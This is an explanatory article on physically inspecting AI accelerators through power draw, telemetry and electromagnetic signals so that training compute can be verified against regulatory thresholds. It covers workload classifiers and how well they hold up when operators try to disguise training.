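# Physical inspection of AI accelerators for oversight

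## Why a chip's physical behaviour reveals what it computes

Physical inspection of AI accelerators is a proposed way to check how companies and governments use AI chips. An accelerator is a chip built for the matrix arithmetic of AI, such as an NVIDIA graphics processing unit (GPU) or a Google tensor processing unit (TPU). While it runs, it draws power, heats up and emits electromagnetic radiation, and its built-in counters record its activity. These signals all vary with the chip's workload, meaning the job it is running, so someone without access to the software can still learn something about the job from them. This matters to regulators because some rules and proposed treaties depend on how much computation a developer used to train an AI model, and that figure generally comes from the developer.

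### What an accelerator does

A modern AI model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in matrices. Running the model means multiplying these matrices by numbers that represent the input. An accelerator does this with thousands of small arithmetic units working in parallel. The usual measure of their work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), such as one multiplication or addition. NVIDIA's H100, a common data-centre chip since 2022, can perform close to 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second.

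The arithmetic units need a constant supply of numbers. A small, fast memory on the chip holds the numbers they are using, and a larger memory in stacks beside the processor holds the weights. On an H100, the larger memory holds 80 gigabytes. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, so it must be split across at least two H100s. Training the same model commonly takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because the chips also store intermediate quantities for updating the weights. The total is then 1.1 terabytes, the full memory of 14 H100s. Accelerators therefore have fast links to their neighbours in the same server and network connections to other servers.

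Different workloads use the arithmetic units, the memory and the links in different proportions and with different timing, and these differences are most of the evidence an inspector has.

### Why computation leaks

A chip represents each bit as a voltage on a wire, and transistors act as the switches that raise or lower it. The wire and the transistors attached to it behave like a tiny capacitor, a store of electric charge. To change a 0 into a 1 the chip fills this store from the power supply, and to change it back the chip drains the charge away. One round trip turns an amount of energy equal to the capacitance times the square of the voltage into heat. Added up over the whole chip, this gives the dynamic power:

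P = α × C × V² × f

Here C is the total capacitance of the circuits, V is the supply voltage, and f is the clock frequency in ticks per second. The activity factor α is the average share of the capacitance that the chip charges in one tick. Transistors also leak a little current when they are not switching, which adds static power equal to the supply voltage times the leakage current.

Most of the information about the workload comes from α. It falls when the arithmetic units wait for data, because few of their transistors switch, and rises during a large matrix multiplication. α also depends to some degree on the numbers involved, since a unit that repeatedly multiplies by zero flips fewer bits than one working through varied values.

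The other terms also affect how much power a chip draws. Chips lower their own voltage and frequency to save energy or avoid overheating, and cutting both by 10% reduces dynamic power by 27% with α unchanged. Leakage grows with temperature, so a hot chip draws more power than a cool one doing identical work. A single reading in watts is therefore compatible with many different jobs. A trace, a recording of one signal over time, narrows them down much further.

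Electromagnetic signals have the same origin. Every current produces a magnetic field, and when the current changes, the field changes too and induces a small voltage in any nearby conductor. An instrument can therefore pick up the field without an electrical connection to the chip. It can also register faster changes than a meter on the power supply, because the supply circuits smooth out the quickest fluctuations before they reach the meter.

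At the scale of a data centre, the power drawn by a large computation is easy to detect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of BLOOM, an open language model whose training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, a steady 150 kilowatts. But a climate simulation or a molecular model can also draw high power for weeks, and Ansari notes that power monitoring alone does not distinguish such work from AI training.

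### The arithmetic of training and inference

Training adjusts a model's weights, and inference uses the finished model to produce outputs. Language models handle text in tokens, each a short word or a piece of a longer one. The amount of arithmetic per token is easy to estimate.

In inference, each token takes one forward pass through the network. The chip does one multiplication and one addition for each weight, or 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Training starts with the same forward pass, in which the model predicts the next token. The chip then compares the prediction with the actual text and runs a backward pass to compute how each weight contributed to the error. For each matrix multiplication in the forward pass, the backward pass has two of the same size. One computes how the weights should change, and the other carries the error back to the previous layer. This adds 4 FLOP per parameter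 per token, for a total of 6.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain the same rule as an approximation for large language models of the standard "dense" design, in which every token passes through every weight:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

In the formula C ≈ 6PD, C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For a model with 70 billion parameters and one trillion tokens, this gives 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹², or 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP. The forward passes account for 1.4 × 10²³ of that and the backward passes for 2.8 × 10²³. The formula leaves out some work that grows with the length of the text the model reads at once, but this work is usually a small part of the total.

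The guidelines describe a second way to calculate the same quantity, from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieved. Their worked examples use a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second for an H100 and assume that the chip achieves half of it. On those figures, the 70-billion-parameter model needs about 236,000 chip-hours, or ten days on 1,000 chips. An outsider might observe two of the four factors, the number of chips and the running time, so this is the method that connects a legal threshold to physical inspection.

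The backward pass can help inspectors detect training. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, point out that it takes about twice the FLOP of a forward pass, so it flips more transistors and uses more energy, whatever the job is called. Telemetry here means readings that a chip takes of itself, which NVIDIA's chips provide through a standard software interface. However, the difference in energy holds per token. For the example model, inference on three trillion tokens takes 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP, the same as training on one trillion, so an inspector who knew only the total energy could not tell the two apart.

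Training a model and running it use the chip differently. Training processes large batches of text, so the chip can use each weight many times once it has fetched it from memory, and the arithmetic units stay busy. Training also repeats the same step thousands of times, and in a large run the chips exchange results at every step. A model that is writing an answer produces one token at a time and has to read its weights from memory again for each token, which often leaves the arithmetic units idle. These are tendencies that software can change. For example, a provider that serves many users at once also works in large batches.

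### Side channels, from smart cards to AI

A side channel, a term from cryptography, is a physical by-product of computation that carries information about that computation. In 1996 the cryptographer Paul Kocher showed that the time a device takes to perform operations with a secret key can reveal the key. In 1999 Kocher, Joshua Jaffe and Benjamin Jun published a method that did the same with power draw, and demonstrated it on smart cards, the small chips in bank and phone cards. The weakness was in the devices, not the mathematics of the ciphers. Their power draw varied slightly with the bits they were handling, and statistical analysis of many recordings could detect the variation. Other researchers soon got similar results from electromagnetic emissions, and card makers began to design chips that leaked less information.

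An inspector of AI chips needs much less information than those attackers did. A key is useless unless nearly every bit is right, but an inspector may only need to know whether a chip is training a model, or roughly how much arithmetic it did last month. However, the people who run the chips may be trying to mislead the inspector, and they can choose what to run and when.

The same signals can also help someone steal a model. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists electromagnetic and timing side channels among the ways to copy someone else's model. Anyone who obtains a sensor's recordings might use them this way, so a developer asked to accept a sensor in its data centre has good reason to ask what else the recordings contain.

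### Thresholds that rest on self-reporting

Regulators adopted computation as a measure because it is easier to monitor and control than the alternatives. According to Ansari, it differs from data, algorithms and finished models in three ways: training runs need large, power-hungry facilities that others can detect, governments can restrict access to advanced chips, and FLOP can be counted. In its guidelines, the European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", but considers it the most suitable criterion for now.

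*Article 51* of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks the model poses to society, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The example model above reaches about 4% of this threshold and would need about 24 trillion training tokens to cross it.

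The United States once had a higher threshold. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP to the federal government. It also covered cloud companies with clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s at the Commission's figure for peak speed. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

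The European rule is now enforceable, though its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP may change. The obligations for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 and enforcement began in August 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Under Article 51, the Commission must amend the threshold when technology makes that necessary. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update despite calls from experts and EU governments. The European Commission's undated page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* still gives 10²⁵ and describes the threshold as under review.

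The developer estimates its own training compute, wherever the threshold is set. Under the Commission's guidelines, which are a non-binding interpretation of the Act, it does this before the main training run starts. If the estimate is over the threshold, the developer notifies the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and describing the method. It may use any method that, in its best judgement, is accurate to within 30%. With that margin, an estimate of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could mean anything from 5.6 × 10²⁴ to 1.04 × 10²⁵, and the top of that range is over the threshold.

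The computation counted under the Act also does not exactly match the computation the chips perform. The guidelines count computation used to generate private synthetic training data, including data the developer discards, although this is physically inference. They exclude failed experiments, safety evaluations and the recomputation of intermediate results to save memory, all of which use electricity. So even a perfect meter on every chip would not produce the number the Act requires. Its readings could show that a declared number is implausibly large or small, but only if the inspector also knew what the jobs were.

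No such check exists at present. Ansari finds that the EU, the US (under the revoked order) and the UK (where developers cooperate voluntarily with a government institute) all relied on developers' own figures and had no independent technical means of verifying them. In November 2026, a group of civil-society organisations, members of the European Parliament and researchers made a similar complaint in a letter to EU leaders. According to Uuk's (2026) summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, they argued that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations and that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims such as those about compute use.

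### Who inspects whom

How much a physical reading is worth depends on who controls the chip. Three cases come up throughout the literature.

In the first, a cloud provider monitors a customer who rents its chips. The provider owns the hardware and runs the software underneath the customer's programs, so it can trust its own readings. It also has billing records that show how many chips the customer used and for how long. However, it can only observe what happens on its own premises. Rahman and Tajdari describe the worry that a developer could divide a training run among several providers so that no single one sees a job above the threshold. To spot this, each provider would need to recognise training on its own machines, preferably without reading the customer's data.

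In the second case, a regulator monitors an operator, the party that runs the chips. Large AI developers often have their own data centres, with no cloud company in between. The operator controls all the software, and any telemetry passes through the operator before reaching the regulator. Rahman and Tajdari accept that their method works in this setting only if the hardware prevents the operator from disabling, altering or faking the readings. However, a regulator can legally demand documents or impose fines when it finds discrepancies.

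The third case is one state monitoring another under a treaty that limits or prohibits certain kinds of training. The inspected state may have the means to tamper with the chips, and no court has authority over both states. Ansari argues that absolute protection against such an adversary is the wrong standard, and proposes the one used by the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspectors, which is that interference should leave evidence. The inspected state also has to assume that the inspecting state, a rival with its own AI industry, would use a sensor to steal models if the sensor allowed it.

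## What accelerators report about themselves

Data-centre chips contain sensors and counters that help operators with cooling, maintenance and debugging. An inspector could use them without installing anything new. The simplest readings are coarse, and collecting them adds almost no overhead. The most detailed readings record every step of a program, and collecting them can make the program run more than ten times slower.

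### The nine basic signals

The standard interface for telemetry on NVIDIA's chips is the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML), which comes with the driver. Rahman and Tajdari read nine of them once a second:

- core utilization and memory utilization, in percent
- memory used, in megabytes
- power draw, in watts
- temperature
- the clock frequencies of the cores and the memory
- traffic to and from the host, the ordinary computer that controls the chip

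Every NVIDIA chip since the Pascal generation of 2016 provides these readings, and collecting them does not measurably slow the workload. At this rate, a chip produces about 780,000 numbers a day, none of which are model weights or text.

Some signals are mainly useful for interpreting the others. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh et al., 2026), a public collection of power recordings, includes runs of three language models on an H100 at several clock speeds. Average power rose from 184 watts at the slowest setting to 535 watts at the fastest. Without knowing the clock speed, an inspector could mistake a slow run for a lighter job.

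Memory use can be similarly misleading. Training needs several times more memory than inference for the same model, but vLLM, a common program for serving models, reserves most of the chip's memory when it starts, so even a small model can appear to fill the chip. The host traffic reading also excludes traffic over NVLink, the fast link between chips in the same server.

### Why 100% utilization does not mean full speed

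NVML's core utilization is the share of time the chip spent running at least one kernel. A kernel is a single program for the chip, such as a matrix multiplication. An H100 has 132 cores, but a kernel that uses only one of them for a full second gives a reading of 100% for that second. Memory utilization is the share of time the chip spent reading or writing its memory, regardless of how much data it moved.

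A chip can also have every core busy yet do little arithmetic because it is waiting for data. An H100 answering one user with an 8-billion-parameter model must read 16 gigabytes of weights for each token, which takes about 4.8 milliseconds at the memory's top speed of 3.35 terabytes per second. The arithmetic for that token would take 0.016 milliseconds at the chip's peak rate. The arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time, even though the chip runs kernels almost without a break.

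*Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (Enskat and Wiesner, 2026) compares reported utilization with model FLOP utilization (MFU), the share of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that goes into operations the model requires, in almost 3,000 training runs on six kinds of chip. On AMD's MI210, reported utilization was 100% in every test. But when the chip processed 128 texts together instead of one at a time, MFU rose from 1.2% to 44.3% and power rose from 72 to 148 watts. AMD's software takes its utilization figure from a counter that registers only whether the chip is active.

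On NVIDIA's chips, utilization started at 40–55% and levelled off near 90%, well before MFU stopped rising. Over the same range of batch sizes, the MFU of an A100, the H100's predecessor, rose from 0.4% to 28.1%, while its power rose only from 189 to 307 watts. An inspector can use utilization to tell idle chips from busy ones, but would badly overestimate the computation by multiplying utilization by peak speed. Power tracks the amount of computation more closely than utilization does, though it is far from proportional.

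### Finer counters and profilers

NVIDIA's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), a monitoring tool for operators of large clusters, fills some of these gaps. Wang and colleagues used it to record, ten times a second, the activity of the cores, the memory and the tensor cores (the units that do most of the matrix arithmetic). They also recorded traffic over NVLink and a running total of the energy each chip had used.

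Newer NVIDIA chips offer similar counters through an extension of NVML called GPM. The monitoring software takes a snapshot of the counters at the start and end of an interval and computes the activity in between. In *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*, Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026) describe monitoring a working cluster of 208 H100s for four weeks at one reading a minute. They calculated power from the running energy total. This suits slow monitoring because two energy readings a minute apart give the average power for the whole minute, whereas readings in watts describe only the moments around them.

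A profiler, a tool for finding out why a program is slow, reports much more detail. According to MLC's *Measuring and Analyzing GPU Kernel Performance*, NVIDIA's Nsight Systems shows on a timeline how kernels, data transfers and communication overlap, while Nsight Compute shows what happens inside a selected kernel. NVIDIA's *Profiling Guide* explains that Nsight Compute starts the program, inserts its own code into it and collects measurements whenever the program launches a kernel. A chip can count only a few kinds of event at once, so the profiler may have to run the same kernel several times.

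*Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) proposes using this tool for oversight, to check the size of a model that someone else is running. The amount of arithmetic in a kernel and the number of bytes it loads depend on the dimensions of the model's matrices, so the counter readings limit which models could have produced them. The code released with the paper (sept-usc, *Wave*) contains tests of two kinds of claim. If an operator claims a minimum size, the program searches for a smaller model that would also fit the readings. If the operator claims a maximum size, it searches for a larger one. If it finds one, the claim may be false. The tests set the claimed limit 25% above or below the true size, and cover an H100 and two consumer chips.

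Rahman and Tajdari report that WAVE used 24 counters per kernel and identified inference workloads with 87–93% accuracy, but added 1,200–5,300% to the running time. A one-hour job would take 13 to 54 hours. Nobody could monitor a large training run continuously with that slowdown. Spot checks are more realistic, since WAVE's size tests needed a model to produce only two tokens. But the operator would know when a check was happening, because the profiler has to start the program.

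The published uses of NVIDIA's tools compare as follows:

| Tool | Readings | Interval | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic NVML signals | Power, temperature, clocks, memory, utilization, host traffic | 1 second | No measurable slowdown |
| DCGM and GPM | Activity of cores, tensor cores and memory; traffic between chips | 0.1 second to 1 minute | Low enough for working clusters |
| Nsight Compute, as used in WAVE | 24 counters for each kernel | Every kernel | 13 to 54 times the normal running time |

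The high overhead comes from the way profilers work, and collecting detailed counters does not always require it. *Penrose* (Davies, 2025), a proposal from an NVIDIA engineer, describes a system that would collect performance counters from chips around the world while they run at full speed, without changes to the hardware. It would combine the data in encrypted form to protect users, and only the chip's designers could read the result. The tests covered 154 applications and 400 hours of running time on 32 chips. The system is meant to help NVIDIA design better chips, but an inspector would also need informative counters, little slowdown and no access to the user's data.

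### AMD's and Google's chips

AMD's ROCm software reports power and utilization much as NVML does. AMD's *Analyzing PC sampling data on CDNA3 and CDNA4 GPU architectures* describes a more detailed method, in which its MI300 and MI350 chips can periodically sample the work in each core. Each sample records whether a group of threads issued an instruction at that moment and, if not, what it was waiting for. This would help to distinguish a chip doing arithmetic from one waiting for memory, which the utilization figure cannot do.

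Researchers have tested AMD's power sensors much less than NVIDIA's. *PowerSensor3* (2025), which presents an open-source power meter, found only a few studies of the AMD sensors' accuracy and speed. In one, researchers read an MI250X's sensor every 10 milliseconds but did not determine the sensor's maximum speed.

Google's cloud service shows customers how busy their TPUs are and how much memory they use. Google's engineers have more detailed tools. *Snap and Replay* (2025) describes one that combines recordings with a simulator. Google used it to study the low-level performance of several of its production language models. Outsiders would find it harder to test the sensors in TPUs than those in NVIDIA's chips, because Google has mostly rented out TPUs and kept them in its own data centres.

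### What inference looks like

When a user sends a request, the chip first processes the whole prompt in parallel (prefill), then writes the answer one token at a time (decoding). *From Servers to Sites* (Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal, 2026) gives typical power draws of 80–90% of the chip's rated power for prefill and 40–60% for decoding. For an H100 rated at 700 watts, that is 560–630 watts during prefill and 280–420 watts during decoding.

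When traffic is light, each request is visible in an accelerator's power draw. Wilkins and colleagues recorded the power draw of an H100 serving an 8-billion-parameter model at an average of one request every four seconds. Power jumped when a request arrived, stayed roughly level while the chip generated the answer, and dropped when the answer was finished. Every large change in power coincided with a change in the number of active requests.

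With more traffic, requests overlap and the chip mixes prefill for some users with decoding for others, so the plateaus blur together. Wang and colleagues replayed recorded traffic to a 32-billion-parameter model on two H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory. During steady traffic, both chips stayed near their power limit, with a few short dips. During irregular traffic, the pair's power draw moved back and forth between about 280 and 1,100 watts. The steepest changes, measured over one second, grew from 35 watts per second in steady traffic to 738 in irregular traffic, with the same model, chips and settings.

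Wang and colleagues also found a formula for the average power of a chip that is serving a model. Leaving out adjustments for clock speed and number format, it is:

P = P₀ + S × σ(z), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

P₀ is the power of a chip that has loaded a model and is waiting for requests, and S is the most power that serving can add. The load z increases with the size of the model, the length of the texts and, over most of the range, the number of simultaneous requests. The function σ converts z to a fraction between 0 and 1 that levels off as z grows. On most H100s in the study, P₀ was 126 watts, and the fitted value of S was 537 watts. For an 8-billion-parameter model with about 512 tokens of text per request, the formula gives roughly 440 watts for one request, 550 watts for 32 and 650 watts for 256.

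Serving 256 users therefore takes only about one and a half times the power of serving one. Across the models and chips in the study, the energy per token fell by a factor of 17 to 72 over this range, which makes it difficult to infer the number of tokens from energy. Predicting power from known requests is easier. The formula predicted average power with a median error of 2.7% in the runs that Wang and colleagues used to fit it, so an inspector with an operator's request logs could check whether the logs are consistent with the measured power.

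Wilkins and colleagues have a similar method for whole data centres. They measured power on A100 and H100 servers, trained a model to predict it from the number of active requests, and combined the model with records of request traffic from Microsoft's Azure cloud. For most server configurations, the median error in total energy was below 5%. The data-centre power profiles are simulations, since Azure supplied only the traffic.

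### What training looks like

Power use follows a more regular pattern during training. To represent training, Wang and colleagues recorded 1,788 runs of fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new examples, and compared them with 405 inference runs. Each fine-tuning run began with two stretches of steady power while the software started up. The chips then repeated a cycle in which they alternated several times between a short forward pass at high power and a longer backward pass with more variable power, then updated the weights.

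The program also saved a checkpoint at regular intervals, after every fourth update in the standard setup. A checkpoint is a copy of the model that lets the program resume after a failure. During each save, computation mostly stopped and power fell close to the level of an idle chip. Large training runs save checkpoints less often, so an inspector would have to watch longer to see one.

Continuous serving has no such pauses, but its power draw can still rise and fall periodically. Wang and colleagues kept 32 requests running at all times on four A100s. Because the requests started together and had answers of similar length, they finished together, and power jumped by about 400 watts every 5.3 seconds when the next group began. Four H200s started a new group every 2.5 seconds, but their power varied only slightly. So a periodic signal alone does not prove that a chip is training. An inspector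 who takes one reading a second would get only two or three readings per 2.5-second cycle, and could not follow individual decoding steps at all.

Training across many chips adds pauses for communication. When every chip holds a copy of the model and works on different data, the chips must combine their results before each update, and their arithmetic units may wait meanwhile. In the fine-tuning runs that used this method, the power draw of a server's four chips rose and fell almost together. When the software instead placed successive layers of the model on different chips, their peaks came one after another. Wang and colleagues recorded only single servers, so their data do not show pauses for communication between servers. They note that large training jobs cause synchronized power swings so big that operators smooth them with software, hardware and energy storage. Smoothing power to protect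 the electricity grid would also remove part of the pattern that an inspector looks for.

In the recordings, energy use was linked to the amount of arithmetic, at least when the setup stayed the same. In one set of runs on H200s, a training step used about 4.5 joules per trillion FLOP plus a fixed 2,200 joules, and this relationship explained 99% of the variation in energy.

Fine-tuning also complicates the rule that a backward pass takes twice the arithmetic of a forward pass. A popular method called LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of added ones. The chip still carries the error back through every layer, but it doesn't compute changes for the original weights, so for most of the model the backward pass takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass. The total is closer to 4 FLOP per parameter per token than to 6, which makes this kind of training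 look somewhat more like inference.

### How accurate the readings are

NVIDIA's power sensor passes the current through a small resistor and measures the voltage across it. If the resistor's true value is 3% off, so is the reading. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested more than 70 NVIDIA chips and checked those they could physically reach against an external meter that took 5,000 readings a second. NVIDIA's documentation listed the accuracy as within 5 watts, but they found errors of up to about 5% in most cases, or 35 watts on a 700-watt chip. Each chip's error was very consistent, so comparisons between two jobs on the same chip were reliable, more so than comparisons between chips.

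Gaps in the measurement can cause larger errors. On the A100 and H100, the sensor updates its reading every 100 milliseconds but measures power during only 25 of them, so changes in the other 75 don't affect the reading. In one demonstration, four repetitions of the same kernel on an A100 produced readings from 80 to 200 watts. When Yang and colleagues ran a test load that switched on and off every 100 milliseconds, the standard deviation of their energy estimates reached 30%. Shifting the timing of the repetitions brought it below 5%. Most of this error should average out over hours of ordinary work, but measurements of individual short events remain uncertain.

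Averaging hides short events too. The standard power reading on an H100 is an average over the past second, so if a chip drawing 300 watts jumps to 700 watts for a fifth of a second, the reading rises only to 380. In 2023, NVIDIA added a faster option that uses the 25-millisecond window described above. The averaging window can also change with the driver. On several chips from the A100's generation, the same power reading covered one second under older drivers, a tenth of a second under version 530 and one second again after that, so an inspector would need to record the driver version with the data. The newest chips that Yang and colleagues tested were the H100 and the GH200, which combines the same GPU with a CPU, so their figures may not hold for NVIDIA's later Blackwell generation.

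Two machines with the same chip can also give different readings for the same job. Wang and colleagues found that an H100 with a model loaded but no requests drew 78 watts on one rented machine and 126 watts on others. Some machines had a lower power limit, between 525 and 599 watts instead of 700. Repeated runs under the same conditions agreed much more closely. In one case, three runs differed by less than 0.7% in average power, although their steepest changes in power differed by 17%.

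External meters generally confirm the built-in sensors over longer periods. Enskat and Wiesner compared the two on an L40 and a Quadro RTX 5000 and found an almost perfectly linear relationship. The external reading was higher by a constant amount because it included the rest of the server. *TokenPowerBench* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined readings from GPUs, CPUs and memory with a meter for the whole server and found that the GPUs typically used more than 60% of the energy. At that share, a server whose four H100s report 700 watts each should draw less than about 4.7 kilowatts in total. If the meter shows much more, either the other parts are using an unusual amount of power or the chips' readings are too low, though the meter cannot show which of the four chips drew the extra power.

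## Identifying what a chip is running

A workload classifier is a program that infers from measurements what kind of job a chip is running. For oversight, the main question is whether the chip is training a model. In 2026, researchers reported accuracies of 97–98% on such tasks, using telemetry or an external current probe, but they tested single servers with job mixes in which training was common. Where training is rare, most alarms would be false at the same error rates.

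### From readings to a label

To build a classifier, researchers first run jobs they choose themselves, so they know the correct label for each recording. They then cut the recordings into short windows. Rahman and Tajdari mainly used 30-second windows and started a new one every 15 seconds, so each window shares half its readings with the next. With nine signals each read once a second, a window contains 270 numbers.

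The software then summarizes each window using the same 166 features. Most are simple statistics of one signal, such as its average, maximum or spread. Others describe timing, such as autocorrelation, which measures how closely a signal matches a copy of itself shifted by a few seconds. If a chip's power alternates between 600 watts for five seconds and 300 watts for the next five, its average is 450 watts, the same as for a chip whose power varies irregularly around that level. But the alternating signal has an autocorrelation close to 1 at a shift of ten seconds and close to −1 at five, while the irregular signal's autocorrelation is near zero at both.

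A learning algorithm then finds rules that connect the features to the labels. Rahman and Tajdari got their best results from a random forest of 400 decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether average power is above a certain value, and ends in a label. The trees differ because the algorithm builds each one from a different random sample of the windows. The forest combines the trees' labels into an estimated probability that the chip is training. A simpler method that adds up the features with fixed weights reached only 89.8% accuracy, so combinations of features evidently matter.

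Finally, the researchers test the classifier on recordings it was not trained on. Neighbouring windows of one run are so similar that a classifier could score well just by recognizing the run, so Rahman and Tajdari used each run's windows only for training or only for testing.

### The MIT Supercloud result

Before 2026, the standard evidence for workload classification was an accuracy of about 95% on jobs from the MIT Supercloud, a research computing cluster. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) provided labelled recordings of 3,430 jobs for others to classify. The jobs trained 26 variants of ten well-known types of neural network, and the task was to identify the variant from seven telemetry signals. The paper's best classifier was right 93% of the time, using one minute from the middle of each recording. *An Evaluation of Low Overhead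 Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (Weiss, McDonald and colleagues, 2022) reported accuracy above 95% using summaries of the whole recording.

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) brought this figure into the debate on AI regulation in *Governing Through the Cloud*, but warned that it might not represent frontier AI workloads in production. Ansari later cited it as the accuracy of identifying AI training. However, the experiment only measured how well a classifier can distinguish one neural network from another, because every labelled job was AI training and there were no inference or scientific computing jobs that could be misclassified as training.

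The test may also have been too easy. A job that used several GPUs produced several recordings with the same label. Weiss and colleagues split their 19,481 recordings into training and test sets individually, not by job, so the classifier may have been trained on one GPU's recording and tested on a very similar one from the same job.

### Training compared with other jobs

In April 2026, Ansari found no systematic test of whether classifiers could withstand deliberate evasion, and no published false-positive rates for detecting training from power draw. Rahman and Tajdari's study, published in June, addressed evasion and reported a false-positive rate for telemetry as a whole. They recorded 1,404 runs, about 117 GPU-hours, on nine NVIDIA GPU models ranging from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. Training accounted for 867 runs, including 421 in which they tried to disguise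 it, and inference for 352. The other 185 included scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining, graphics and idle chips.

The random forest correctly labelled 98.2% of windows as training or not training. It recognized 98.9% of the training windows (recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others (false-positive rate). Accuracy was almost as high with windows of only five seconds. In a separate test with undisguised jobs, the researchers left each workload out of the learning data in turn. Accuracy on the omitted workload averaged 97.6%.

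The classifier also worked on unfamiliar chips. When it was trained on eight GPU models and tested on the ninth, its accuracy on undisguised jobs was 100% for eight of the nine held-out models and above 99% for the other, the B200. The training data probably included many of the same programs running on the other chips, so this tested new hardware more than new software. Variety in the training data was important, as a classifier trained on just one consumer GPU often scored below 50% on data-centre chips. Accuracy stayed above 90% when a classifier trained on one data-centre chip was tested on another.

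Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, got a similar result without telemetry. They measured the current drawn by one H200 with an external probe and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 open language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. Accuracy was still about 95% at 1/256 of the original sampling rate, so very fast measurements were unnecessary. An operator can't falsify the probe's readings through software, as it could with telemetry.

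### Disguised training

In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari wrote programs meant to disguise model training as other work, then retrained the classifier on examples of them. This produced 20 families of disguise. A classifier trained only on undisguised jobs caught every example of some families and none of another. Once trained on examples from a family, it caught every example of that family.

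To test the classifier on unfamiliar disguises, Rahman and Tajdari withheld each family in turn from its training data. The average detection rate was 92.2%, and it was at least 99.6% for the four families that spread training over several GPUs in one server. They attribute the higher rate to communication between chips, which is difficult to hide. The classifier's nine signals do not include NVLink traffic, so it can only have detected this communication through its effects on other readings.

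In the fifth round, the operator knew how the classifier worked and could design disguises to evade it. The classifier from the previous round caught as few as 6% of the disguised runs. After Rahman and Tajdari retrained it on some of these disguises, it caught between 43% and 87% of runs that used disguises it had not seen. An inspector would reach those higher rates only after realizing that the classifier had leaked and collecting new examples. None of the multi-GPU disguises came from this round, so the 99.6% figure does not cover an operator who knows the classifier.

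Gargiulo and Kulp tried four disguises on the H200. Their classifier detected three of them at least 99% of the time, even when the disguise being tested was left out of its training data. It detected the fourth in 48–88% of recordings, depending on the model. An extra rule raised this to at least 98%, but they had designed the rule for that disguise. The four disguises cut training speed by between 28% and 69%, so a disguised run would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long as an undisguised one.

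### The energy argument

Rahman and Tajdari argue that the inspector has a lasting advantage because training uses about three times as much energy per token as inference. An operator can move this extra energy use around, but cannot avoid it without giving up the training. They expect classifiers to rely more on energy as operators learn to defeat other features.

Telemetry does not include token counts. An H100 running an 8-billion-parameter model at half the chip's peak speed could process about 31,000 tokens a second when reading prompts, or about 10,300 when training, but it may draw about the same power in both cases.

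The classifier's design accounts for this problem. In the version proposed for deployment, one random forest separates AI from other jobs using all the features, and a second separates training from inference. The second relies on patterns over time and ignores absolute levels of power, memory use and clock speed, because they depend too much on the particular model and chip.

Rahman and Tajdari also tested whether a single number, arithmetic intensity, could replace those patterns. Arithmetic intensity is the number of FLOP a chip performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. They measured 286 non-training configurations on an H100, and 35% had an arithmetic intensity in the range typical of training. They chose these configurations as difficult cases, so the proportion among everyday jobs could be lower.

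Energy readings from outside the chip can still reveal some disguised jobs. On a desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared the GPU's telemetry with readings from a meter at the wall socket. The rest of the computer drew 68–80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific jobs but 180–230 watts during several of the disguised ones, which kept the main processor busy. The GPU's telemetry did not show this extra work. The argument about tokens would also work again if the inspector had a reliable count of the tokens a chip had served, because training would then appear as unexplained energy use.

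### From eight chips to a data centre

Rahman and Tajdari tested servers with at most eight GPUs and trained models with up to 70 billion parameters. Frontier clusters contain many thousands of chips, and the tests did not cover the network connections between servers. The study also left out inference for many simultaneous users, which is a large part of the legitimate work in an AI data centre. The false-positive rate for such work could be higher or lower than 3.06%.

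Training may be easier to recognize at larger scale. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* that the repeating cycle of training changed the power draw of a single busy A100 by only a few watts, out of about 370. In a large run, thousands of chips pause together roughly once a second to exchange results, and their combined power draw dips much more deeply.

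They had no recordings from a large data centre, so they simulated one with a single large job and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs in the background. Their detector looks for a regular cycle in the total power and follows it if its frequency drifts. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the detector recognized at least 96% of large training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

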